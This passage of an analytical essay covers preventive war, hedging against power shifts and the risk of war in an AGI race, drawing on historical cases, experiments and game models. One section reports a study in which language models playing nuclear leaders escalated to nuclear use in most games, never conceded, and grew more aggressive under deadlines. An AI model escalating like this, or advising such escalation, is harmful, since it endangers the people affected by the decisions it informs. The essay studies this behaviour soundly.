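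The war suggests that this belief was wrong. From late 1914, German troops in trenches held most of their line in France for nearly four years. Germany may therefore have had a better hedge than its leaders realised, although trenches in France would have done little for Austria-Hungary, the ally they also feared losing.

Historians still disagree about how far German leaders wanted a European war and how far they merely accepted the risk of one. Fritz Fischer argued that they were trying to dominate the continent. If he was right, better defences might not have kept the peace, because German leaders wanted more than safety.

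Japan had less time because the United States cut off oil exports to Japan in 1941. Japanese forces had to live on their reserves, and each month of waiting left them weaker. Japan's leaders decided to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies, and they attacked Pearl Harbor partly to keep the American fleet from interfering. They could have tried to recover their oil supply by giving up their conquests in China, but they found that unacceptable.

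Some scholars blame Japan's decision to attack more on domestic politics and poor judgement than on a reasoned fear of decline. The Japanese navy had long known that the United States could outbuild it. Japan's lack of a good hedge made an attack more tempting without improving its chances of winning.

### The United States and the Soviet bomb

American officials discussed preventive war against the Soviet Union for almost a decade. In January 1952 President Truman wrote in his private journal about giving Moscow an ultimatum that would have meant all-out war, though he never sent one. In May 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed that President Eisenhower consider deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet thermonuclear weapons became a serious threat. Eisenhower had asked his National Security Council more than once whether the country should get ready to fight,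 but that autumn he approved a policy paper stating that the United States and its allies must reject preventive war.

Historians differ over how close preventive war came to being a real option. Bernard Brodie, a nuclear strategist of the period, recalled that it was a live issue only for a small but earnest minority. Marc Trachtenberg argues that the idea was common in the early atomic age and not confined to a fringe. The two claims are partly compatible, since a minority can include generals, senators and cabinet members. In a Gallup poll of July 1950, just after the Korean War began, 14 per cent of Americans favoured declaring war on the Soviet Union at once.

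The United States could hedge by rearming, and it began to do so on a large scale in 1950. But the same weapons could have prepared it to attack. In September 1950 an article in *Time* magazine called for a military build-up followed by a showdown with the Soviet Union by 1953. An observer could not have learned from counting tanks and bombers whether the government was planning such a showdown or trying to make one unnecessary.

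Rearmament does not seem to have changed public opinion much either. The share of Americans who wanted immediate war had fallen only slightly by the end of the Korean War. The case is therefore good evidence that a government can arm heavily and still reject preventive war, but weak evidence that it rejected war because it had armed.

### China's first bomb

The American debate over China's nuclear programme is much better documented. According to one of his advisers, President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test would probably be the worst event of the 1960s. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security assistant, later dismissed the White House's discussions of an attack as talk without serious planning.

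Declassified documents contradict Bundy. Burr and Richelson (2000) found in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* that the administration had sounded out Moscow about joint action against the programme and had discussed commando raids with the Nationalist government on Taiwan. In December 1963 the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for a conventional air attack on the Chinese sites. The attack would have needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack instead.

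Kennedy's own intentions are less clear. Burr and Richelson, like the historian Gordon Chang before them, believe he wanted to explore military action with the Soviet Union. Lawrence Freedman argues that the president had nothing specific in mind and was not pressing for a strike. The plans do not show which view is right, since governments prepare for many operations they never expect to carry out.

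Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, made the argument for living with a Chinese bomb. In a study he circulated in October 1963, he concluded that the bomb would not change the balance of military power in Asia for the indefinite future. Because American forces could strike China but China could not strike the United States, he thought it very unlikely that China would use nuclear weapons first unless its own territory was under serious attack.

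Johnson worried more about China's neighbours, who might lose confidence in American protection and come to terms with Beijing. He proposed reassuring them and keeping enough conventional forces nearby to answer a Chinese probe quickly without relying on nuclear weapons. The United States was already doing most of this. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes the study's advice that "present policies require no change". According to the study, even Chinese intercontinental missiles would not remove the basic asymmetry between the two countries.

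In April 1964 Johnson completed a second study, this time of the attack itself. He considered four methods:

- An open American air attack would take too many flights to destroy the targets completely.
- Taiwan's air force could not carry out the raid alone, and the United States could not convincingly hide its help.
- A ground attack by agents inside China was impractical because there were no such agents.
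- A team of 100 saboteurs dropped from the air could do great damage, but could not destroy a facility completely.

Johnson noted that a successful attack would remove India's immediate reason for building its own bomb, and perhaps Japan's too. But he thought it would delay China by only four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground with stronger air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and American intelligence might not have found all the targets.

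The running example shows how Johnson's two studies fit together. A raid with an even chance of delaying a loss of 3.6 by four periods is worth 0.62, and its expected cost is 1. If the state's existing forces already cancelled three-quarters of the loss, the raid would be worth only about 0.15. On these invented figures, the raid is a poor choice even without the hedge, and the hedge makes it much worse. Johnson likewise thought that an attack would achieve too little and that the danger was too small to justify the risks of attacking.

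On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided it would be better to let China's nuclear test happen than to make an unprovoked attack alone, and the president agreed the same day. They left open the option of attacking if war broke out for another reason, and they wanted to ask the Soviet Union again about acting together. Ten days later Bundy raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin took a Chinese nuclear capability for granted and said the weapons had no importance against either the Soviet Union or the United States.

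The Diplomat's title credits the State Department study with preventing a nuclear war, which is more than the documents support. Secretary of State Dean Rusk liked the first study, and a White House official told Bundy that it left less reason to attack. But planning continued for months at the Pentagon and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), and Bundy thought that a later summary of Robert Johnson's views understated the political consequences. Rusk sent the president a highly condensed version, but Burr and Richelson could not establish whether the president saw the April study. The president was also running for re-election as the candidate of peace. The most reasonable reading is that Soviet refusal and the risks of attacking alone discouraged an attack, and that American superiority made it tolerable not to act.

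The case also shows an advantage of hedging that a cost comparison can miss. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and in late August 1964 they predicted that China would not test a bomb until after the end of the year. China exploded a uranium bomb on 16 October. The uranium came from a plant at Lanzhou, which had produced its first satisfactory bomb material in January. Robert Johnson had thought the plant might never be finished.

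One of the covert plans was to sabotage a site at Baotou, where the analysts believed China had a plutonium reactor. A successful raid there in the summer of 1964 might not have delayed the test, but American nuclear superiority protected the United States whichever plant made the bomb. To attack a weapons programme, a state needs to know where the important work is happening. It usually doesn't need to know this to protect itself against the finished weapon.

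### The Soviet Union and China in 1969

Five years after Dobrynin dismissed the Chinese bomb, Soviet officials were hinting that they might attack China's nuclear sites. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in March 1969, and that summer a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to such an attack. The two countries opened border talks in October, and no attack followed.

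Whether Moscow intended to strike or was trying to frighten China into negotiating remains disputed. The Soviet Union had used threats this way before. In September 1964, during an earlier border quarrel, Nikita Khrushchev warned that it would defend its frontiers with all the means it had, including its most modern weapons.

The Soviet Union may have held back from attacking China in 1969 partly because its arsenal was still far larger, which left it well protected. But an attack had also become less attractive, because China had by then tested both atomic and hydrogen bombs and might have been able to retaliate. We cannot tell from the outcome alone which consideration weighed more.

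### The attacks that never entered the record

Historians can list wars much more easily than attacks that governments considered and dropped. The American debate over attacking China became public only in 1988, when Chang published his findings, and a senior official's interview describing Kennedy's thinking stayed secret until 1994. For a quarter of a century, anyone listing states tempted by preventive war could have unknowingly left this case out.

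Leaving out cases that stayed peaceful can make preventive motives look much more dangerous than they are, and can hide the effect of a hedge. Suppose there have been 100 power shifts large enough to tempt a declining state to attack. In 40 of them the state had no adequate hedge, and half led to war. In the other 60 the state had an adequate hedge, and a tenth led to war. Historians know about all the wars but only some of the peaceful cases.

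| | No adequate hedge | Adequate hedge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wars, all of them known | 20 | 6 |
| Cases that stayed peaceful | 20 | 54 |
| Peaceful cases that historians know about | 10 | 9 |
| True risk of war | 50% | 10% |
| Risk of war in the known cases | 67% | 40% |

In this example, war follows a tempting power shift in 58 per cent of the known cases, but the true figure is 26 per cent. States without a hedge appear about 1.7 times as likely to fight as states with one, but are actually five times as likely. The comparison is distorted because the example assumes that peaceful cases are harder to find when the state had a hedge. That seems plausible, since a government that feels safe may drop the idea of attacking before anyone writes a plan.

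Researchers can reduce the problem by searching for decisions not to attack, as Fuhrmann and Kreps did for nuclear programmes. Their method still depends on what archives have released, and democracies generally release more than dictatorships do.

Statistical studies of war face other difficulties. Many compare pairs of countries to test whether changes in relative power make conflict more likely. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) describes a continuing empirical debate about how much preventive war explains, including a 2003 contribution by Douglas Lemke. It notes that Lemke and others have found the subject very hard to measure. A researcher would need to know both the expected size of the shift in power and how much leaders care about the future. A president who expects to leave office next year may worry less about a threat ten years away than a monarch would.

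In 2009, Bearce, Floros and McKibben tried to estimate how much governments care about the future from public information. They assumed that governments look further ahead when they belong to many of the same international organisations, when their economies are growing quickly and when the next election is distant. Tingley doubts that these indicators measure only concern for the future. Fast growth, for example, also makes a country stronger, so a link between growth and war could have several explanations.

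### A commitment problem in the laboratory

In a laboratory, a researcher can set how long a game is likely to last. Tingley had pairs of students play Fearon's model for money. In each period, player A offered player B a share of a prize worth one point. If B accepted, the game might continue to another period. If B refused, a computer ran a lottery, the winner took the whole prize for the rest of the game, and both players paid 0.2 points.

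B represented a declining state. Its chance of winning the lottery was 0.7 in the first period and 0.3 in every later one, and both players knew this. The two versions of the game differed only in the chance that play would continue after each period, which was 0.7 in one and 0.3 in the other. This probability served as the discount factor.

With a 0.7 chance of continuing, the lottery was worth about 2.13 points to B in the first period. Accepting even the entire prize was worth only 1.56, because B could expect poor offers afterwards, so the theory predicts that B will refuse every offer. With a 0.3 chance of continuing, the lottery was worth 0.8, and the theory predicts that B will accept any offer of at least 0.73.

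Tingley recruited 72 students, 36 for each version. Everyone in a session of 12 played every other person once, then played them all again. The table gives the percentage of first-period offers that B refused.

| | Long future (0.7) | Short future (0.3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All offers, first time through | 54% | 55% |
| All offers, second time through | 63% | 51% |
| Offers of 0.7 or more, first time through | 43% | 24% |
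| Offers of 0.7 or more, second time through | 61% | 35% |

Once the students had some experience, those with more to lose in the future refused more often, as the theory predicts. The overall difference of 12 percentage points is fairly weak evidence, because its one-sided p-value of .08 is above the usual .05 threshold. The 26-point difference among generous offers is much stronger evidence, with a p-value below .01.

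Low offers explain part of the gap between the two results. When the future was short, A offered only 0.63 on average the second time through, and B had good reason to refuse anything below 0.73. Many of those refusals were responses to a bad offer rather than to a commitment problem, and most of them drop out when only generous offers are counted.

Behaviour still fell well short of the theory, which predicts that B will refuse every offer of 0.7 or more in the long game and accept nearly all of them in the short one. About four in ten generous offers in the long game ended in peace even though refusing was worth more to B. The students may have misjudged the odds, disliked gambling or felt that an offer of most of the prize was fair.

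Experience moved participants towards the prediction. Tingley tested whether teaching had the same effect by having students in a game theory course play the long version either before or after a lecture on repeated games. Students who had heard the lecture were 9 percentage points more likely to refuse, but the margin of error ranged from 5 points less likely to 25 points more likely, so the lecture may have made no difference.

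Tingley acknowledges that political leaders may not behave like students. Military officers or officials might understand the game sooner, and earlier research suggests that conservatives, who were few in his sample, are more willing to support preventive war. He sees no reason why these differences would reverse the effect of a longer future. That is a fair point about the direction of the effect, but the experiment is weak evidence of how often real governments would fight, because a refusal in the laboratory cost 20 cents.

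The experiment also let B only accept an offer or gamble, with no way to hedge. The results therefore bear on why a declining state might attack, but not on whether protection would stop it. Adding a free hedge would be a small change that could test this. In the long game, a hedge that cancelled a little over 60 per cent of the fall in B's chances would make accepting the whole prize as good as the lottery. If students who could use such a hedge still refused generous offers as often as before, that would seriously weaken the main argument for hedging.

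### Officials and experts imagining AGI

No government has faced a rival on the verge of AGI, so researchers have asked people to imagine it. In the Day After AGI exercises, as RAND describes them, participants play the senior officials on the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The group discusses a crisis, considers options its staff have prepared and recommends a response to the president.

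*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reported on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion trying to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claimed that it had just reached AGI and asked for direct government support.

Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response that would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures. They also gave more serious thought to measures that would help American AI development but could make relations with China less stable. Participants who were more worried about AI's risks to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

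This fits the theory well, because a lasting first-mover advantage would be a large and sudden shift in power. The participants also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would give its owner a lasting advantage. Based on the earlier figures, knowing this can be worth as much to a state as complete protection.

The exercise does not show that the belief caused the advice. Nobody assigned the participants their views on AGI, and a person who already favours a hard line against China may also find a decisive Chinese lead easier to imagine. To separate the two explanations, an exercise could give half of the groups an intelligence estimate predicting a lasting advantage and the other half an estimate predicting a brief one.

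"More aggressive" also covers many kinds of action. Many participants recommended investing more money, relaxing energy regulations and giving AI companies access to government data. Those measures would speed up American progress without an attack on anyone, though China might regard them as a threat. Predd and colleagues describe the participants' reasoning rather than counting votes for each option, so we cannot use their account to estimate the probability that a real committee would choose force.

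### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) replaced the human players with AI language models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action. The actions ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear launch, and the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to simulate an accident.

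At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one, and in the other two an accident raised GPT-5.2's choice to that level. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

Some of the scenarios set a rising power against a declining one, and in all of these games Payne found arguments for acting before the balance of power shifted. But the scenarios encouraged such arguments. Claude, playing the rising power, justified an early move by citing its instructions, which said the opportunity might not come again, so it had not identified the window of opportunity independently.

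Deadlines made GPT-5.2 more aggressive. Without a deadline, it was restrained and lost all four of its matches against the other models. In games that ended on a fixed turn, it won six out of eight, and the median of its most escalatory action in each game rose from 175 to 900, on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. A deadline works like a closing window, since a player who is behind has nothing to gain by waiting.

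Payne points out that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios could have caused part of the change. A fixed last turn also exaggerates the pressure on most declining states. When the game ended, the losing side had no later years in which to rebuild, find allies or benefit from a hedge, and the winning side did not have to live with the destruction. Real leaders would have to consider both the chance of recovery and the damage from the war.

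The tournament is also a doubtful guide to human behaviour because its players never gave anything up. Real leaders sometimes do. Khrushchev, for example, withdrew his missiles from Cuba in 1962. Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. He does not propose letting language models make nuclear decisions, and he calls his own scenarios deliberately artificial.

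The results matter more directly for governments that use language models to help analyse crises. Anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have thought it cautious. A model that recommends patience until the prompt includes a short deadline could push a declining state towards an attack at the worst moment, especially if the person writing the question already believes a window is closing. Officials could check for this by asking the same question several times, with different deadlines and with the available hedges listed among the options.

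## Applying the test to a power shift driven by AI

AI could make a declining state of either a country that falls behind or a leader that expects to lose its monopoly. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, divides the contest between the United States and China into four phases. At first both states are pursuing AGI. Then one is close to achieving it, then only one has it, and finally both have it.

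While two governments are both pursuing AGI, neither knows which of them will decline. When one is close to achieving it, the other has reason to fear the shift in power that would follow. Once one state has AGI, its rival may keep losing ground for years as the leader turns the technology into wealth and weapons. But the leader then has something to lose too, because its advantage will shrink when the rival catches up. CNAS adds that these phases may blur together if AGI emerges gradually or unobserved.

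A state that is behind in AI may not see itself as declining. In his chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, because it expects to be better at using the technology. Its leaders might also doubt that the US government could control AGI built by a private company. A nuclear power with little AI of its own, such as Russia, has fewer ways to catch up and so more reason to fear a lasting loss of power.

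### Preventing a monopoly or preserving one

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios for how the pressure to act early might lead to a war over AGI. They concluded that the probability of war is low, but that a state is more likely to start a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. Another version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, gives the same result for "preventive attacks", which also include raids short of war.

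Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, discusses the paper in his newsletter. Clark, in *Import AI 430*, quotes its four main variables:

- the characteristics of the expected shift in the balance of power
- how effective different kinds of preventive action would be
- what they would cost
- how inevitable leaders think a conflict is, including excessive demands by the rival once it is stronger

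The earlier tests already cover most of these variables. The list does not separately include the resources a hedge requires, although an effective hedge that requires few resources can make an attack unnecessary even when the other variables favour attacking.

The running example suggests one reason a monopolist might be more easily tempted to attack than a follower. For a state with a 0.9 chance of winning a war today, a fall of 0.033 in that chance over one period is enough to make attacking worthwhile. A follower with a 0.4 chance would need a fall of 0.089. A monopolist can also use AGI in the attack and knows from experience what it can do, while a follower has to guess.

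However, a monopolist that waits may end up roughly equal to its rival, which is easier to accept than being dominated by it. The United States let its nuclear monopoly end in 1949 without going to war. That is only one case, but it fits the finding that war is unlikely even where the temptation to attack is greatest.

### How soon AGI might arrive

The contributors to the 2025 collection disagree by decades about when to expect AGI, partly because they mean different things by it.

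| Author | Expected arrival | What would have arrived |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miles Brundage | By the end of 2027 | Computers do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people |
| Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe | Early to mid-2030s | AI matches or surpasses people across most economically valuable work |
| Karl Mueller | Not before the 2030s | AI does a broad range of complex tasks better than people and can improve itself |
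| Sarah Kreps | In 15 to 30 years, or about 2040 to 2055 | AI reasons, learns and plans by itself across many fields, even under uncertainty |

Brundage bases his forecast on a change in how companies train models. A model first learns language and general knowledge from a large part of the internet, then learns to solve harder problems by trial and error. He expects this training to take AI past human ability wherever the model can get feedback on whether it has succeeded. Programming and mathematics provide such feedback quickly, but a war between nuclear powers does not. The same method could therefore produce an excellent programmer long before it produced a reliable war planner.

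Almost a year later, CNAS described AI progress as steady and declined to judge when or whether AGI would emerge. A state choosing hedges does not have to settle that question either. If it prepares for 2030 and the shift comes in 2045, it will have bought some equipment too early. If it prepares for 2045 and the shift comes in 2030, it may have no protection when it needs it. It should therefore plan its quickest measures around the early dates.

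### How large the lead is

The same lead in months can mean very different gaps in capability. Suppose the amount of useful work a model can do doubles every six months. A rival six months behind then has half the leader's capability. If AI speeds up AI research until the doubling time is one month, the same lag leaves the leader 64 times as capable as the rival.

Wildeford and Delaney judged American and Chinese AI capabilities to be only months apart. Brundage likewise expects other states to stay close behind the United States by default, because the leading companies are far from ready to stop skilled government hackers from stealing their models. A state that stole a model would still need enough computing power to adapt and run it.

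Whether a follower has reason to attack can depend on how long it needs to catch up. Suppose each period in the running example is a year, and the follower's chance of winning drops from 0.6 to 0.4 when the leader reaches AGI, then returns to 0.6 when the follower reaches it too. If the follower needs one year to catch up, waiting is worth up to 4.24, compared with 4 for attacking now. If it needs two years, waiting is worth only 3.92.

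Copying the leader's technology can therefore work as a hedge. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first. Better security at AI laboratories would prevent such copying and lengthen the lead. This is a drawback of measures that are sensible for other reasons, such as keeping dangerous models away from terrorists.

Export controls can have a similar effect. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that on 16 November 2026 the United States announced new rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. President Trump also suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. A two- or three-year lag in chips need not mean an equal lag in AI, since China makes its own chips and can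 improve its methods. If the AI lag were that long, the follower in the example would be better off attacking than waiting to catch up.

### What a rival can see

Governments can observe a good deal about each other's AI. Kreps lists published evaluations, disclosures about models and the amount of computing power used to train them. Brundage expects an intermediate degree of transparency by default, but he notes several gaps. One country can secretly control computers in another, and outsiders who know where computers are may not know what those computers are being used for. A laboratory can also find a better training method that gets more from the same chips without any visible change.

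Published models are a useful guide only if companies release them soon after building them. Brundage wrote in 2025 that companies typically gave outside testers between a few days and a few weeks before a release, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. He saw this as evidence of haste, but it also let rivals see new capabilities sooner. If a company holds back a model because it is dangerous, or gives it only to its government, the delay grows again, and rivals may not see the models they most need to know about.

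An unreleased model can also matter if the company uses it to build the next one. Keeping a model secret for six months hides a twofold advance if capability doubles every six months, and a 64-fold advance if it doubles every month.

### From a capable model to usable power

Better AI does not change the balance of power until a state can use it. In his chapter, Fearon emphasises how much comes between an idea for a weapon and its use: physics, engineering, production, and the exercises in which armed forces learn to fight with it. He thinks AGI may have its largest military effects by making a country's arms industry more efficient, which would depend as much on politics and organisation as on AI.

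Suppose a new weapon takes two years to design, one to test, three to produce in quantity and one for troops to master, seven years in all. If AI cuts the design time to a tenth, the total falls only to 5.2 years. If it also halves the time for everything else, the total is still 2.7 years.

Mueller expects major economies and armed forces to take more than a few years to integrate AGI after it arrives. Even if Brundage is right about 2027, that would put most of the military effect in the 2030s. Brundage warns that AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, as it regularly does in the private sector. But a software company can switch to a better model in an afternoon, while a navy that wants to track submarines must first build and deploy sensors.

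Cyberattacks are the most important exception, because they need few factories. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that a shortage of expert staff has been the main limit on what states can achieve with them, and that AI will ease this shortage. A state that fears a sudden shift should therefore protect its command networks and power supplies before it worries about new missiles.

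CNAS thinks AGI could affect the balance between the United States and China through five mechanisms: military power, economic growth, influence over the world's information, political effects at home and abroad, and loss of control over the AI itself. Losing control of the AI could weaken the state that reached AGI first. CNAS also points out that AGI would have to do valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and that turning it into power may sometimes be unworkable.

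A declining state can use the delay to adapt its ordinary forces. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) recommends that the US military look for ways to use AI to support mass, deception, cyber resilience and mission command, in which junior commanders decide how to carry out their orders. Large numbers of cheap weapons and units that can fight without constant instructions would also help a state whose rival had better AI. Several of these changes would take much less time than building a submarine fleet.

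### Whether ambiguity or speed is more dangerous

Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when governments know something important is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that a fast and fairly open race could be safer than a slow and murky one. Once AGI existed, governments could also use it to simulate how a rival would interpret their actions and so avoid misunderstandings.

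Brundage considers speed itself a danger. Companies and states in a close race have reason to neglect safety and security, and leaders have less time to understand what is happening. He describes a "flash war", in which automated systems react to each other so quickly that fighting escalates before people can intervene. He also fears a preventive attack by a state that believes a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

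The running example supports Brundage's point about speed in the case of preventive attack. Suppose leaders see an even chance that a ruinous shift will come without warning within three years. The risk is then about 21 per cent a year, above the 17 per cent at which an unprotected state does better to attack. If they see the same chance spread over twenty years, the risk is only 3.4 per cent a year.

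Kreps could reply that a longer period allows more mistakes. If a government has a 2 per cent chance each year of wrongly concluding that its rival is about to succeed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 6 per cent over three years and 33 per cent over twenty. Whether this outweighs the first effect depends on how the government responds to an alarm, and a government with a reliable hedge can take the time to investigate.

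Kreps's case for speed also depends on her assumption of moderate transparency, because a state that cannot see the shift coming gains nothing by waiting for a warning. She accepts that secretly developed systems close to AGI would increase ambiguity and fuel an arms race, so her case for openness is stronger than her case for speed. Her hope that AI could help governments understand each other is less well supported, since one language model in Payne's simulated crises became far more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

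Mueller argues that the true pace of progress matters less for deterrence than what leaders believe about it. Leaders who think AGI is near and decisive may attack a programme that was never going to succeed, while those who think it is hype may stay calm during a real shift. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* observes that uncertainty might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks over an unclear danger.

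Anyone advising a government therefore faces a dilemma. Clark points out that warning leaders about powerful AI could make them more willing to attack, because an attack is most likely when they expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting advantage from being first. But leaders who do not know about the danger will not hedge against it. The safer course is to present the warning together with the available hedges and a realistic estimate of how long AI takes to become military power.

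Public statements are weak evidence of what leaders believe. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump called the United States the world leader in superintelligence, his administration's preferred term for AI. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), he described it as "almost completely good" and opposed any measure to control it. Xi Jinping has called for international cooperation and open-source AI. Neither leader spoke as if he expected a rival's AI to threaten his country's survival. But both had other reasons to sound confident, since Trump was promoting an American industry and Xi was courting developing countries.

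### Games with and without an attack

Game theorists at RAND have modelled the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) let two countries choose between a baseline pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. In the model, exactly one of them develops AGI. Both are more likely to accelerate when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks of haste. If the risks look larger than the benefits, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

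The model contains no option to attack, and the country that comes second still receives a positive payoff because it can adopt the winner's technology. A state that expected that payoff would have little reason to start a war. Both countries also share the same view of the risks and rewards, which rules out the mistaken beliefs that concern Mueller.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a game in which the United States and China would grow most by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other. He then adds "wonder weapons" that follow from an AGI breakthrough, repeated play and preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising because players who expect to meet again can often sustain cooperation by threatening to punish cheating, but that threat may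 be weak in a race that one breakthrough could end. When Root includes accumulating risks to both sides, such as misuse or loss of control, cooperation against the spread of AGI becomes possible.

None of these additions is a hedge. An invented game shows how much difference a hedge could make. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the other state has the same choices and payoffs.

| Its own choice | Rival holds back | Rival sabotages | Both resilient, rival holds back | Both resilient, rival sabotages |
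| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Sabotage | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

When both AI sectors are vulnerable, sabotage is better whatever the rival does, and each state gets a payoff of 1. If both are resilient enough that sabotage gains little and does little harm, holding back is always better and each state gets 3. Each should therefore be willing to give up as much as 2 for that resilience. Frelinger and Mueller hope their Rideout strategy will have this effect, though the payoffs here are based on the assumption that resilience works.

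### Three kinds of AI shift

The three cases below use the running example, with one period equal to one year. They show how the result depends on speed and visibility and do not estimate what any real government faces.

| | Slow and visible | Fast and visible | Fast and hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The shift | The chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.3 over ten years | The chance falls from 0.6 to 0.2 in one step, two years from now | The state may lose everything within a year, without warning |
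| Hedges that could be ready | All of them, including submarines if the state orders them now | Dispersal, decoys and isolated command networks | Those already in place, and dispersal of existing forces |
| Best choice | Waiting, while starting work on slow hedges | Waiting at first, then relying on protection | Protection, or waiting if the danger is very unlikely |
| What would reverse it | The same fall within four years | Quick hedges that cancel less than five-sixths of the fall | No working hedge and a risk above 17 per cent |

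#### Slow and visible

If the chance of winning falls by 0.03 a year, each year's drop is well below the 0.067 that would make war tempting. The rival can keep the peace by conceding about two-thirds of the prize in the first year and less after that. Waiting remains the best choice even if domestic politics prevent the rival from conceding more than 0.7 of the prize.

The main risk is that progress speeds up. If the same fall took five years, each step would be 0.06 and peace would hold as long as the rival could concede almost everything. If it took four years, each step would be 0.075 and the state would attack at the start. A hedge that halved each step would make waiting the better choice again, as long as the state gave up no more than about 0.26 for it.

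A state can put off decoys and dispersal until it sees the pace increasing, but it cannot wait that long to order submarines, which take about a decade. If it ordered them in late 2026, it would have them in about 2036, which is early by Kreps's forecast but late if AI began to change the military balance soon after 2030.

#### Fast and visible

A state that foresees a sudden shift two years ahead has a reason not to attack yet. If the rival concedes the whole prize during those two years, waiting and then attacking is worth 5.14 today.

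An unprotected state would attack when the two years are up, because staying at peace would then be worth only 1. The quick measures can prevent that attack only if they cancel more than five-sixths of the fall. If they cancel nine-tenths, peace is worth 4.24 at that point before subtracting their cost, and protection is better than attacking if it costs less than 0.24 then, or about 0.19 today.

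A nuclear power that cares mainly about its own territory might reach that level of protection with dispersed missiles and a secure command network, especially if Fearon is right that second-strike forces will survive. A state that depends on distant allies or has no nuclear weapons probably could not, and it would do better to use the two years to negotiate limits on the rival's growth.

The case for waiting also weakens if the rival uses the two years to disperse and harden its data centres, as Clark reports that Burdette and Demelash recommend. The state can still wait if it expects to lose some of its ability to attack, as long as an attack after two years would be worth about 2.6. In the example, this means that its chance of winning must stay above 0.46. If it expects its chance to fall below that and has no adequate hedge, it has reason to attack at the start.

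#### Fast and hidden

In the hidden case, the result depends on the probability that leaders assign to the danger. Suppose a sceptical government sees a 25 per cent chance that its rival will reach AGI within a year, a 20 per cent chance that the rival could then turn it quickly into decisive power, and a 60 per cent chance that it would use that power to take everything. Multiplied together, these give a risk of 3 per cent. A government more impressed by AI might put the first two chances at 90 and 50 per cent, which raises the risk to 27 per cent.

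| Leaders' estimate of the risk | Waiting without a hedge | Waiting with a reliable hedge costing 0.2 | Attacking now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 4.49 | 4.37 | 4 |
| 27% | 3.63 | 4.16 | 4 |

The sceptical government does best to wait without buying anything, at least if it does not value survival separately from the prize. The other government should hedge, but it will attack if it has no hedge. If its hedge would be ready a year too late, waiting is worth only 3.4. The two governments face the same rival and differ only in their beliefs, which is Mueller's point.

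Even a small risk calls for some protection if it continues. At 3 per cent a year, the chance of losing everything over the decade needed to build submarines is about 26 per cent. Dispersal and command networks could be ready within a year, when the risk would have reached only 3 per cent. The state should therefore begin with them, even if it plans to rely on submarines later.

Secrecy also makes a limited raid less attractive, since an attacker that cannot tell which data centre matters is unlikely to stop the programme.

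#### When both sides have nuclear weapons

An attack is worth 4 in all three cases, assuming no risk of nuclear retaliation. If there is a 2 per cent chance of retaliation that would bring a loss of 100, an attack is worth only 2. In the hidden case, an unprotected state then attacks only when the risk reaches 44 per cent, rather than 17 per cent. The reliable hedge raises this threshold by the same amount. In the fast and visible case, a 3 per cent chance of retaliation makes an attack no better than accepting the whole decline.

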